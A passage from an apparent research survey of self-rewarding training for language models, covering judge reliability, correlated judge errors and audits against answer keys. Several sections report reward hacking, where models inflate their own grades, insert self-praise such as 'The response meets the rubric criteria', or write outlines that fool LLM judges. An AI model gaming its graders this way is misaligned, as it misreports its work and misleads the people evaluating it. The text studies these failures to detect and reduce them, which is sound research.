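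The claim is plausible, but its proof relies on assumptions that real language models don't meet. It treats answers as points in a continuous space with a smooth one-to-one mapping to representations, but answers are strings of discrete tokens. It also doesn't account for changes in the mapping when the weights change. $C$ depends on the pair and the model, so if $C$ has grown by a later round, a smaller distance need not mean a smaller gradient.

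Even if the bound holds, it doesn't show that self-rewarding drives the distance to zero. The evidence for that comes from measurements, taken in runs where the model kept improving. Llama-3.1-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in each of the four rounds, by 4.6, 3.7, 0.5 and 2.4 points. The gains became smaller and less regular, but "collapse" is too strong a word. Small gradients also don't always produce small updates, because Adam, a standard training algorithm, rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. If those gradients are mostly noise, the model can keep changing in unhelpful ways.

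### Pairing answers from different stages of training

The remedy in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* takes the two answers from different versions of the model. Each round works as follows:

1. The current model and the initial model each write seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and the current model scores all fourteen.
2. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one.
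3. DPO on these pairs turns the current model into a temporary "future" model.
4. The future model writes seven more answers, which the current model scores. If the best of them beats the chosen answer, it takes its place.
5. DPO trains the current model on the revised pairs, and the team discards the future model.

In the first round the current model is the initial model, so step 1 only doubles the number of samples. The older answers begin to have an effect in the second round. Because each round trains two models, the team compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

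| Llama-3.1-8B | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 8.73% | 5.96% | 6.3% |
| Self-rewarding, four rounds | 19.92% | 19.69% | 8.8% |
| Rejected answers from the initial model only, four rounds | 25.73% | 29.06% | 13.4% |
| Full method, two rounds | 27.94% | 29.44% | 14.6% |

Changing the source of the rejected answers produced nearly three-quarters of the improvement in the length-controlled rate and almost all of the improvement in the uncorrected rate. The future model added about two points, in half as many rounds.

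On the controlled measure, the advantage was 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B, five for Mistral-7B and three for Llama-3.1-70B. For Llama-3.2-3B, the uncorrected win rate rose from 3.42% to 8.20% while the controlled rate hardly differed, which suggests that the extra wins came mostly from longer answers. Llama-3.1-8B also did slightly better on tests with answer keys, scoring 56.3% against 55.0% on grade-school maths and solving about four more of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test.

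A wide gap between the two answers isn't enough to make training work. The team also ran SPIN, which uses reference answers from the dataset as the chosen answers and the model's own as the rejected ones. In two versions of SPIN, the controlled win rate never passed 10%. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives a reason for caution about any method that keeps the gradient large. DPO can lower the probability of both answers at once, and the rejected answer can dominate the update. Lowering the probability of an old answer that the model now rarely writes may then do little to improve its current answers.

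The method also doesn't correct the judge, since the current model still does all the scoring. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scored responses from a larger pool gives the judge's biases more influence over which pairs are selected. When the researchers replaced the self-judge with a separate judge, AutoJ-13B, the second round raised the uncorrected win rate from 31.30% to 35.40% but lowered the controlled win rate from 26.61% to 19.87%.

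Rejected answers can also come from outside the loop. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used chatbot replies that had dissatisfied real users, which GPT-4 identified from the rest of the conversation. The policy wrote the chosen answer after seeing the user's complaint and an instruction to improve, and no judge scored the pair. In a comparison run, the policy wrote both answers. With Qwen2.5-7B and about 11,000 pairs, the controlled win rate after two rounds was 42.72% using the replies that dissatisfied users and 37.06% in the comparison run. The starting model had scored 42.06%, so the outside answers mainly prevented a decline. With the 14-billion-parameter model and 4,000 pairs, the comparison run did better, at 47.28% against 43.48%.

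### Softening labels when successive models disagree

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses unreliable labels instead. When two answers are about equally good, a loop that must pick a winner produces a confident label with little evidence for it. The next model learns from that label and then labels the next batch. The team expected this to matter most for models of around 7 billion parameters, which are poor at grading through a written prompt. Their loop therefore ranked answers by the DPO-implied reward, $d(y)$, with the initial model as the reference, rather than by written grades.

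The method, also called CREAM, estimates how far to trust a round's labels by asking whether the previous model would have given the same ones. The current model writes five answers to each prompt, and both models rank them. Kendall's $\tau$ measures their agreement over the ten possible pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked the opposite way}}{\text{all pairs}}, \qquad C = \text{average of } \frac{\tau + 1}{2}$$

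This $C$, unrelated to the constant in the gradient bound, is the share of pairs that both models put in the same order. If they agree on eight pairs out of ten, $\tau$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.8. The loss then mixes each label with its reverse:

$$\mathcal{L} = C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^+ \succ y^-) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y^- \succ y^+)$$

The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the preference for the chosen answer gets stronger. The mixed loss is lowest when $\sigma(\hat r) = C$, so with $C = 0.8$ training moves the model toward an 80% preference and weakens any stronger one. With $C = 0.5$, training moves the model toward no preference.

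The team tested Llama-3 on five sets of questions with answer keys, covering science, social reasoning and grade-school maths. The loop's prompts came from the training portions of the same sets. The table gives average accuracy, which started at 80.24%.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 80.99% | 80.71% | 79.32% | 75.55% | 68.59% |
| CREAM | 81.72% | 83.37% | 83.65% | 83.08% | 82.73% |

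The unsoftened loop lost almost 12 points overall and 19 on grade-school maths. The model kept learning from bad labels, which is worse than the stall that *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* predicts. CREAM prevented most of the damage, though its accuracy peaked in the third round.

The method may not work by identifying unreliable pairs. When the researchers gave each prompt its own value of $C$, accuracy after two rounds was 82.24%, lower than the 83.37% they got with one average for the whole round. They attribute the difference to the average being a less noisy estimate of how uncertain the labels are. In practice, $C$ set how strongly a whole round trained the model and did little to separate good pairs from bad ones.

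The average value of $C$ in the first round is 0.39 in one table and 0.73 in another. If 0.39 is right, the loss put more weight on the reversed labels than on the original ones, yet accuracy still rose. In later rounds $C$ was between 0.81 and 0.92, so the labels were only lightly softened. High agreement may partly reflect small updates, since two models that barely differ will rank answers alike even if both rank them badly.

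With the weaker Llama-2, two rounds of self-rewarding cut average accuracy from 49.35% to 40.08%, while CREAM raised it from 49.35% to 50.51%. Labels from an outside reward model, supplemented by the answer keys, raised it to 59.35%. CREAM's softened labels limited the damage from the model's ranking errors but added little new information. With Llama-3, whose own rankings were presumably better, CREAM slightly outperformed the outside labels.

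### Keeping pairs on which two signals agree

A model trained with DPO can rank answers by the verdict it writes as a judge or by the reward implied by $d(y)$. Zhou and colleagues compared the two rankings during ordinary self-rewarding on Mistral-7B and found that they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance. The rankings disagreed just as often on pairs the model had just trained on, where the implied reward should closely follow the labels. The judge therefore seems to have contradicted about half of its own labels from one round earlier.

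Their method, self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR), starts with two randomly chosen answers and no label. The implied reward gives a probability that one is better. The judge gives another, averaged over two prompt templates with the answers in both orders. When either probability is above 0.7 for one of the answers, an extra loss term pulls the other signal toward it and makes that signal more confident. DPO trains only on pairs for which both signals currently pick the same winner:

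$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{1}[\text{both pick the same answer}]\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they agree and 0 otherwise. The weight on the consistency term is $\alpha$, which the team set to 1. Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.81% to 24.92% on Mistral-7B and from 22.06% to 35.02% on the instruction-tuned version, where ordinary self-rewarding gained half a point or less. Answers doubled in length on Mistral-7B, and scores on grade-school maths didn't improve on either model.

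The filter explains only part of the difference. SCIR's judge was trained on a human preference dataset to compare answers in pairs, while the baseline's judge scores them one at a time. SCIR also penalises length. In the last round on Mistral-7B, the controlled rate still rose from 18.49% to 22.43% without the agreement filter, so the filter accounted for about 2.5 points of the full 6.4-point gain. Removing the consistency term lowered the rate by 2.2 points.

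On RewardBench, the judge test on which Mistral-7B's written verdicts were no better than chance, labels were more accurate on pairs where both signals agreed than when either signal was used alone. But the consistency term trains the signals to agree, and their agreement rose with each round. As this training makes the signals more alike, their agreement becomes weaker evidence of which answer is better.

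### Errors a model makes every time

If two signals are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$ and err independently, the share of correct labels among the pairs they agree on is

$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If two signals are each 60% accurate and their errors are independent, they agree on 52% of pairs and are right on 69% of those. If their errors are identical, they agree on every pair and accuracy stays at 60%. Signals from one model, or from two successive versions of it, are likely to share many errors.

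Length bias is an obvious case. If the judge overrates long answers in two consecutive rounds, the two rankings agree, $C$ is high, and CREAM trains on the bias at nearly full strength. In SCIR, the implied reward can also lean toward long answers, so the filter would keep pairs that reflect the bias. Zhou and colleagues added their length penalty for this reason, and without it answers in the last round were about 140 characters longer.

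Research on question answering suggests that models often repeat their errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model gives the same wrong answer in 15 further samples. Across Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. A detector based on variation between samples scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones, where guessing would score 0.5. A stronger policy may therefore make fewer of the errors that a consistency filter can catch.

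Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found the same with newer models. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions in several versions, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered. Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency score of at least 0.8, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. Keeping only the consistent answers would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. This would help, but most of the wrong answers would remain, and further sampling is least likely to expose those.

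Both studies tested answers to questions, not rankings of answer pairs, so their percentages don't apply directly to CREAM or SCIR. They also differ on how much a second model would help. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B recurred in Llama-3.1-70B. Zhang and colleagues found that their two models shared 159 consistent errors, whereas about 45 would be expected if the models made mistakes independently. Some of that overlap is unsurprising, because the same questions can be hard for both models and multiple-choice questions have few wrong answers to choose from. Still, a judge from another model family can share the policy's errors.

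## Experiments on self-grading, self-preference and self-praise

In a self-rewarding run, the answers, the grades and the judge all change together, so it is hard to tell why the scores rose. Some smaller experiments have changed one part at a time. In the simplest, a model's reward is the grade it gives itself.

### Making the grade the reward

In November 2025, Africa and Ting reported training Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. The first two have right answers. For summaries, the external score was ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

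The study compared three conditions. Inflation is the model's average grade for itself minus its average external score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures are approximate.

| Condition | Model grades itself | Reward | Inflation, summaries | Inflation, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score | – | – |
| Honest | Yes | External score | 0.55 | Near zero or negative |
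| Selfgrade | Yes | Its own grade | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions use the same prompts, so the difference between them comes from whether the grade determines the reward.

The training method was REINFORCE, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. In each of 500 rounds the model wrote a response and received a reward. The rounds cycled through 100 examples, so the model saw each one five times. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a self-grade $g$, the weights move in the direction

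$$(r-b)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(g \mid x, y)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a running average of recent rewards. The first term in the square bracket changes the answer and the second changes the grade. In the Selfgrade condition $r = g$, so the second term pushes the average grade up. In the Honest condition $r$ depends only on the answer, and the second term averages out to zero, because no grade earns more than any other. The name "Honest" is therefore a little misleading. That condition removes the reward for generous grading but doesn't reward accurate grading, so a model that overrates itself at the start has no particular reason to stop.

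### Why full marks are the best policy

Africa and Ting also prove a short lemma about when manipulating a measurement beats doing the task. It makes three assumptions about an agent whose reward at each step lies between 0 and 1:

1. Some action $a_w$ always produces an observed reward of 1.
2. Every honest action $a$ produces at most $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, where $r_{\text{task}} < 1$.
3. The action $a_w$ is available in every state.

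Suppose the agent discounts each further step into the future by a factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$. An agent that always chooses $a_w$ collects a total of $V = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and no policy can do better. The steps after the first are therefore worth at most $\gamma V$, whatever the agent does first. An agent that starts with $a_w$ and continues optimally collects $1 + \gamma V$, while one that starts with an honest action collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma V$. Starting with $a_w$ is therefore better by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is always positive.

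For a self-grading model, $a_w$ is giving any answer and then grading it full marks. A model that grades itself honestly gets an average reward below 1 unless its work is perfect.

The proof is correct, but its assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, since they give the agent an action that always earns the maximum. The lemma identifies the best policy but does not show whether training will find it. The experiment tested this, and 500 rounds of a basic algorithm were enough to bring Llama's grades on summaries close to the maximum.

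The lemma also doesn't imply that the answers will get worse, because a correct answer and a nonsensical one earn the same reward if both get full marks. This fits the mixed results. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, while Mistral inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat good work and generous grading as two separate sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do much of the arithmetic and nothing in the reward made it stop. Llama's arithmetic accuracy did rise near the end of training, but within wide error margins, so it's unclear whether it would have recovered in a longer run.

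### How much of the inflation is overrating

The 0.92 on summaries is the hardest figure to interpret, because a self-grade and a ROUGE score are on different scales. A good summary can score low on ROUGE because it uses different words from the reference. Even the control model, which was trained to raise its ROUGE score, reached only about 0.20. If a model wrote equally good summaries and graded them 0.75, its inflation would be 0.55, yet a human reader might well agree with the grade. The inflation of 0.55 in the Honest condition is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence.

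The difference between the two conditions, 0.37, is more informative because the mismatch of scales affects both, but grade inflation explains only part of it. If the Honest model's summaries scored about 0.20, like the control's, its average grade was around 0.75, compared with 0.95 or more in the Selfgrade condition. Higher grades would then account for a little over half of the difference. The rest would come from the Selfgrade model's worse summaries, which scored 0.05.

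Film reviews provide a cleaner comparison because a grade can be read as the chance of being right, and accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Inflation was near zero or negative when the grade didn't count toward the reward and about 0.20 when it did.

Africa and Ting conclude that inflation is worse on ambiguous tasks, where honest work is likely to earn less, so the certain reward for a high grade becomes more attractive sooner. That may be true, but the cap on grades explains part of the pattern. Grades can't exceed 1, so a model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly can't show an inflation above 0.20, while one with a low ROUGE score has far more room to inflate its grades. Ambiguous tasks also have a problem that these figures wouldn't reveal. Even a model that grades its summaries sincerely will learn to satisfy its own preferences, which may differ from the reader's.

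The result applies to training that includes the grade in the update. Training with a meta-judge does this, and scores inflated there too, but the usual self-rewarding loop leaves the grade out. The experiment therefore supports keeping the text of the grade out of what the reward reinforces. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, which might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it. Their experiments don't test that, and the two models they used showed no sign of it.

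### Ratings that rise without any training

A model's ratings can diverge from human ratings even when the model is not being trained. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise college application essays over five rounds using its own feedback. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author under different prompts. In each round, the judge rated the essay from 1 to 10 on grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote the essay.

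The team started from 23 essays written by people and varied how many previous rounds of the conversation the author and judge roles could see. Each role saw either one or three, which gives four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model. Three human annotators with a background in the humanities rated each essay using the same rubric. No annotator saw two essays from the same sequence, so none could rate an essay higher just because it improved on the previous version.

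The experiment also used an "offline" judge, the same model with the same rubric, which saw one essay at a time and took no part in the conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the conversation and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar. On the other items, the human scores stopped improving after one revision or got worse. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human scores were rising again by the end.

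One of the published GPT-3.5 sequences shows that the ratings could change when the text barely changed or didn't change at all. The essay describes a student whose choral speaking team doesn't turn up to practice. The first revision mostly rephrased it, with "the wind was howling so loudly" becoming "the wind howled loudly", and the judge raised the score for detail from 5 to 8. The second revision changed some more words and added two sentences about leadership at the end, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9. The third revision was identical to the second, but the judge lowered depth from 9 to 8 and detail from 9 to 7.

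Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge share blind spots because they are the same model, so revisions drift toward text that both misjudge. This explanation seems incomplete, because their offline judge had the same weights as the other two roles, yet its scores for the same essays stayed close to the human ones. The inflation in ratings therefore depended on the conversation. A judge that has just given advice may give credit for seeing it followed, whether or not the essay is better.

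But the comparison of contexts doesn't quite fit that explanation either. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of previous rounds, and larger with three than with one. When they saw different amounts, the gap was no longer statistically significant, even where the judge could see more of the conversation. Pan and colleagues conclude that a shared context matters more than a long one. With 23 essays in each setting, though, the test may have missed a real gap, so this finding needs a larger test before anyone relies on it. The finding about model size comes from two models, both now old.

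The study always used the same model as author and judge, so it can't show whether separate weights would have helped. It found that the same weights can give quite different ratings depending on what else is in the prompt. Most self-rewarding loops already use the safer arrangement, in which the judge grades each answer in a fresh prompt, as the offline judge did. A loop that puts earlier drafts and the judge's own earlier feedback in the judge's prompt would be closer to the arrangement that failed.

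### Does a judge favour its own text?

People who call a self-judging model self-flattering may mean that it prefers text because the text is its own. Researchers call this self-preference. The best-known early evidence comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own news summaries also favoured them more.

Early tests of this kind could mistake quality for bias, because a strong model that picks its own answer 80% of the time may have written the better answer 80% of the time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the judge's verdicts with those of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and counted as bias only the extent to which the judge favored its own answers more than they did. This correction depends on the three models, which may have biases of their own, for example toward an authoritative tone.

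Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that tests for self-preference count a judge as biased when it votes for its own answer even though that answer is worse. This tends to happen on questions the judge finds hard. It may be close to guessing on them, in which case it would be just as likely to vote for a bad answer it didn't write.

They tested this by swapping the author. Take a question on which judge $J$ wrote a worse answer, $o_J$, than some reference answer $o_R$. Find another model $K$ whose answer $o_K$ is also worse than the reference. If $s_J(x, A, B)$ is the probability that the judge votes for $A$ over $B$, the self-preference that remains is

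$$T = \text{average of}\;\big[\,s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)\,\big]$$

On AlpacaEval instructions, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers with a probability of 37.6% and for other models' inferior answers with a probability of 32.7%, so only 4.9 percentage points are attributable to authorship.

Over 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the older methods measured. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The averages hide large differences, as this selection shows:

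| Judge | Task | Votes for own inferior answer | Left after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AlpacaEval | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | AlpacaEval | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Competition maths | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Competition maths | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

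The last row comes from a repeat of the 2024 experiment, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. GPT-4 was much less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern, and both models did so again on a second set of news articles. Under this control, the study that made self-preference well known no longer provides evidence for it, at least for these two models.

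The bias hasn't disappeared, however. In the Qwen2.5 family, the larger judges were wrong less often but favoured themselves more when they were wrong. The 32-billion-parameter model was about twice as likely to vote for its own inferior answer as for another model's. Some of these figures are based on few cases, such as 20 for the 72-billion-parameter model on competition maths. On open-ended tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse. Roytburg and colleagues also had the judge reason before giving its verdict, as earlier work had recommended. The effect was inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to favour themselves more.

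The remaining bias towards a model's own text can't change how the judge in a self-rewarding loop ranks answers if the policy wrote all of them. It could matter where a loop mixes in answers from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the model, or where the judge also decides whether the trained model beats a rival. A judge might also prefer whichever of its own answers is most typical of its style, which this test doesn't measure.

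The part of the effect that the control removed is more concerning. These judges often voted for bad answers to questions they couldn't answer well themselves, almost regardless of the author. Using another model of similar ability as the judge would remove the authorship effect but leave most of the errors, and reducing those would require a judge that is better at the task.

### Answers that praise themselves

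A model can also praise its answer within the answer itself, where the judge will read it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, June 2026) describes this happening in a large training run at Qwen, Alibaba's model developer. Qwen was training a model to simulate computer environments by predicting what the computer would return after an action such as a terminal command or a click.

A language model judged each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The policy learned to put praise inside the predicted output, with phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its scores without making the simulation more accurate.

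Zuo and colleagues describe the training judge only as an "LLM judge", and name GPT-5.2 only as the judge for their benchmark. The case is therefore evidence that policies can learn to flatter a language-model judge, but not that self-judging caused the flattery.

They applied three remedies together:

- For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and returned right or wrong. This signal had a tenth of the weight in the reward.
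- The judge's instructions separated content with only one correct value, such as the contents of a file written earlier, from content that merely had to be plausible. The former had to match exactly, so praise there earned nothing.
- The training system extracted only the marked prediction, so the judge never saw the policy's reasoning or any praise in it.

The last of these remedies can't remove praise from the prediction, where the quoted example appeared, so the other two presumably did more to reduce it. Zuo and colleagues didn't test the remedies separately. There is some evidence that the training as a whole improved the simulation. On a separate set of checks based mainly on fixed rules, the smaller of their two models improved from 48.2% to 57.3%, although that comparison covers all three stages of training, not just the one with the judge.

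In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models to answer science questions, with Qwen3-32B as a separate judge that checked each answer against a rubric. In one run, the policy first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was instructed to maximise the rubric score. The policy was then trained with GRPO against the judge. When asked for a derivation in statistical physics, it described the derivation instead of giving it, stated that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer full marks, but gave 0.648 to an answer from a different run, which contained actual formulas.

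By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers. In 41.2% of the groups used by GRPO, all eight answers had full marks, so the scores no longer gave the policy any information about which was better. The team then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore claims of quality and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only about 0.02 of the fall came from a programmatic check that the quotations were real and had content, so the judge itself could mostly distinguish an answer from a claim of quality when instructed to.

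Wang and colleagues trained another policy by having it write its own answers while the larger model, which could see the rubric, supplied next-word probabilities at each point. After GRPO with the same judge, only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and regrading with stricter instructions lowered its score from 0.894 to 0.889. The low rate of flagged answers is good evidence that how a policy learns before reinforcement learning affects which tricks it finds. The small drop in score adds little, because the team regraded only the flagged answers, which were too few to lower the score much.

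The size of the collapse may also depend on the grader. GPT-4o-mini, told to give no credit for such claims, graded every answer in a held-out set. It gave the first training method 0.682 with the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.815 with the 7-billion-parameter model, and gave the second method 0.735 and 0.829. These scores may come from different points in training, but they suggest a smaller problem than the fall to 0.404 does.

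*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar finding from earlier work, in which models learned to write long self-evaluations that fooled the judge. The earlier researchers proposed adding rubric criteria against such self-evaluations. Qwen3-32B was a separate model with fixed weights, so using a separate judge doesn't prevent this kind of reward hacking. Similarly, Zhou trained a Gemma model on its own verdicts, and the wrong maths answers it produced also fooled a Qwen judge.

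Instructions against self-praise are easy to add and probably worth including, but they deal with only one trick. Wang and colleagues repeated the first training method without telling the larger model to maximise its score. The policy then learned to write outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it listed points to discuss and told the reader to provide a quantitative example, but did neither itself. The answer received 30 marks out of 30. By step 896, a search for this pattern flagged 42.6% of the policy's answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

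## Self-judged training audited against hidden correct answers

In most of the runs described so far, a language model assessed whether training had worked, so any bias it shared with the judge used in training would have looked like progress. Maths problems with a single correct number avoid this. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) used them to measure how much a model's approval of its own answers can rise without a gain in accuracy. After one round of training, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, although the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

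### How the audit works

The audit used the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, whose answers are whole numbers that a program can compare exactly. The training problems came from a separate part of the dataset. Neither the policy nor the judge had access to the answer key, and training used the key only in one control experiment. The policy therefore could not learn to pass the audit without solving the problems.

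With its reasoning mode turned off, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, giving a final answer and a short trace of its working in a fixed format. The same model then judged each answer from the problem, the final answer and the trace. It scored correctness from 0 to 1 and accepted answers that scored at least 0.5. The judge was instructed to be strict, solve the problem independently and ignore any instructions inside the answer. The model was then trained with DPO for at most 96 steps on pairs of an accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem.

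Only one round of training separates the two main measurements, so the model labelled all the pairs with its starting weights. Zhou used the same weights to grade the new answers. The judge was in effect a frozen copy of the starting policy, so the rise in approval must come from changes in the answers.

### How the error rates make up the gap

The judge–truth gap depends on the policy's accuracy and the judge's two error rates. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $f$ the false-positive rate, and $m$ the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a share $a(1-m)$ of all answers rightly and $(1-a)f$ wrongly. Subtracting the accuracy gives

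$$\text{gap} = a(1-m) + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)f - am$$

Since $f$ can't exceed 1 and $am$ can't be negative, the gap is at most $1-a$. It reaches that maximum when the judge accepts everything.

Zhou ran the experiment three times with different random seeds. In the run with seed 0, accuracy after training was about 0.20, and the judge accepted 0.906 of the wrong answers and about 0.965 of the correct ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy was therefore $0.80 \times 0.906 - 0.20 \times 0.035 \approx 0.718$, out of a possible 0.80. The judge accepted correct answers only about six percentage points more often than wrong ones, so its approval carried almost no information about correctness.

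Averaged over all three runs, the pass rate (the share of answers the judge accepts) rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The gap between them grew from 0.507 to 0.736. Zhou calls the ceiling on this gap falsifiable, but it follows from the definitions, so no experiment could falsify it. The empirical finding is that a single round of training took the gap to about nine-tenths of its highest possible value.

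The ceiling still shows where a large gap is possible. A model that is right 95% of the time can't have a gap above 0.05, even if its judge accepts every answer, so a small gap doesn't prove the judge is good. Wrongly rejected answers can also cancel out wrongly accepted ones, so the false-positive rate is more informative about the judge than the gap is.

Some of the gap exists before any training. In *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models judged answers written by three other models, and every judge accepted more answers than were correct. Averaged across all tasks, the excess ranged from 11 to 22 percentage points, depending on the judge. On GSM8K it was only 1 to 7 points, probably because too few of the answers were wrong for the excess to be larger.

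### Larger models and a correct reward

Zhou repeated the experiment with four sizes of Qwen3 on a slightly easier sample of 128 test problems. The ceiling in the last column is 1 minus the accuracy after training.

| Model | Accuracy | False-positive rate before | Pass rate after | Gap after | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.180 → 0.159 | 0.673 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.305 → 0.299 | 0.652 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
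| Qwen3-8B | 0.320 → 0.331 | 0.441 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.422 → 0.391 | 0.608 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

Larger model size gave little protection against reward hacking. The 8-billion-parameter judge accepted the fewest wrong answers at the start, yet it ended closest to its ceiling. The largest model had the smallest gap mainly because it got more answers right, which left less room for a gap.

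In a control experiment, Zhou used the answer key as the reward and kept the rest of the procedure. Accuracy rose by about three points and the inflation did not appear, so the judge's errors had caused the inflation, not DPO or the answer format. Even a correct reward improved accuracy very little under these conditions, so the judge's errors explain little of the flat accuracy in self-judged training. They did make the policy appear to improve a lot when little improvement was possible.

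### Wrong answers that other judges accept

If a policy raised its score by exploiting quirks of one judge, a second judge would catch the errors. Zhou tested this by giving the answers to judges that had taken no part in training. Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong answers from before training and 57% of those from after. For Gemma-3-12B the figure rose from 76% to 92%, and Qwen3-14B still accepted 77% after training. The policy was therefore not just exploiting quirks of the Qwen3-4B judge.

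The rise was uneven, though, and the other judges were already lenient before training. The clearest sign that training created new shared errors is that all three model families accepted 255 wrong answers after training on problems where they had not all accepted the policy's earlier answer. For 117 of these problems, no judge had accepted the earlier answer.

Wang (2026) found weaker transfer in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies with GRPO against separate frozen judges, then had Llama-3.2-3B judge the wrong answers that had fooled them. Answers that had fooled a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge fooled Llama hardly more often than the policy's original errors did. Answers that had fooled the 3- and 7-billion-parameter judges partly transferred. This may be because a weak judge can be fooled by errors that only it would miss, whereas an answer has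 to be more generally convincing to fool a strong one.

Requiring several judges to agree did little to help. When Zhou accepted an answer only if Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accepted it, 55% of the wrong answers still passed in the seed-0 run and 65% on average over the three runs. The judges' shared errors explain only part of this. Even if the judges had erred independently, 47% of the wrong answers in the seed-0 run would have passed, because Llama accepted 57% of them and the other two judges each accepted about 90%.

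The overlap between judges' errors matters more on harder tasks. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs, with reasoning allowed, for 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. Three judges accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of the wrong programs. A strict panel, which accepts a program only if all three judges do, was clearly better than any single judge, but it still accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected if the judges erred independently.

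Other research also suggests that a panel of judges provides less independent information than its size implies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families classified how pairs of sentences relate to each other. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. On one benchmark, the panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

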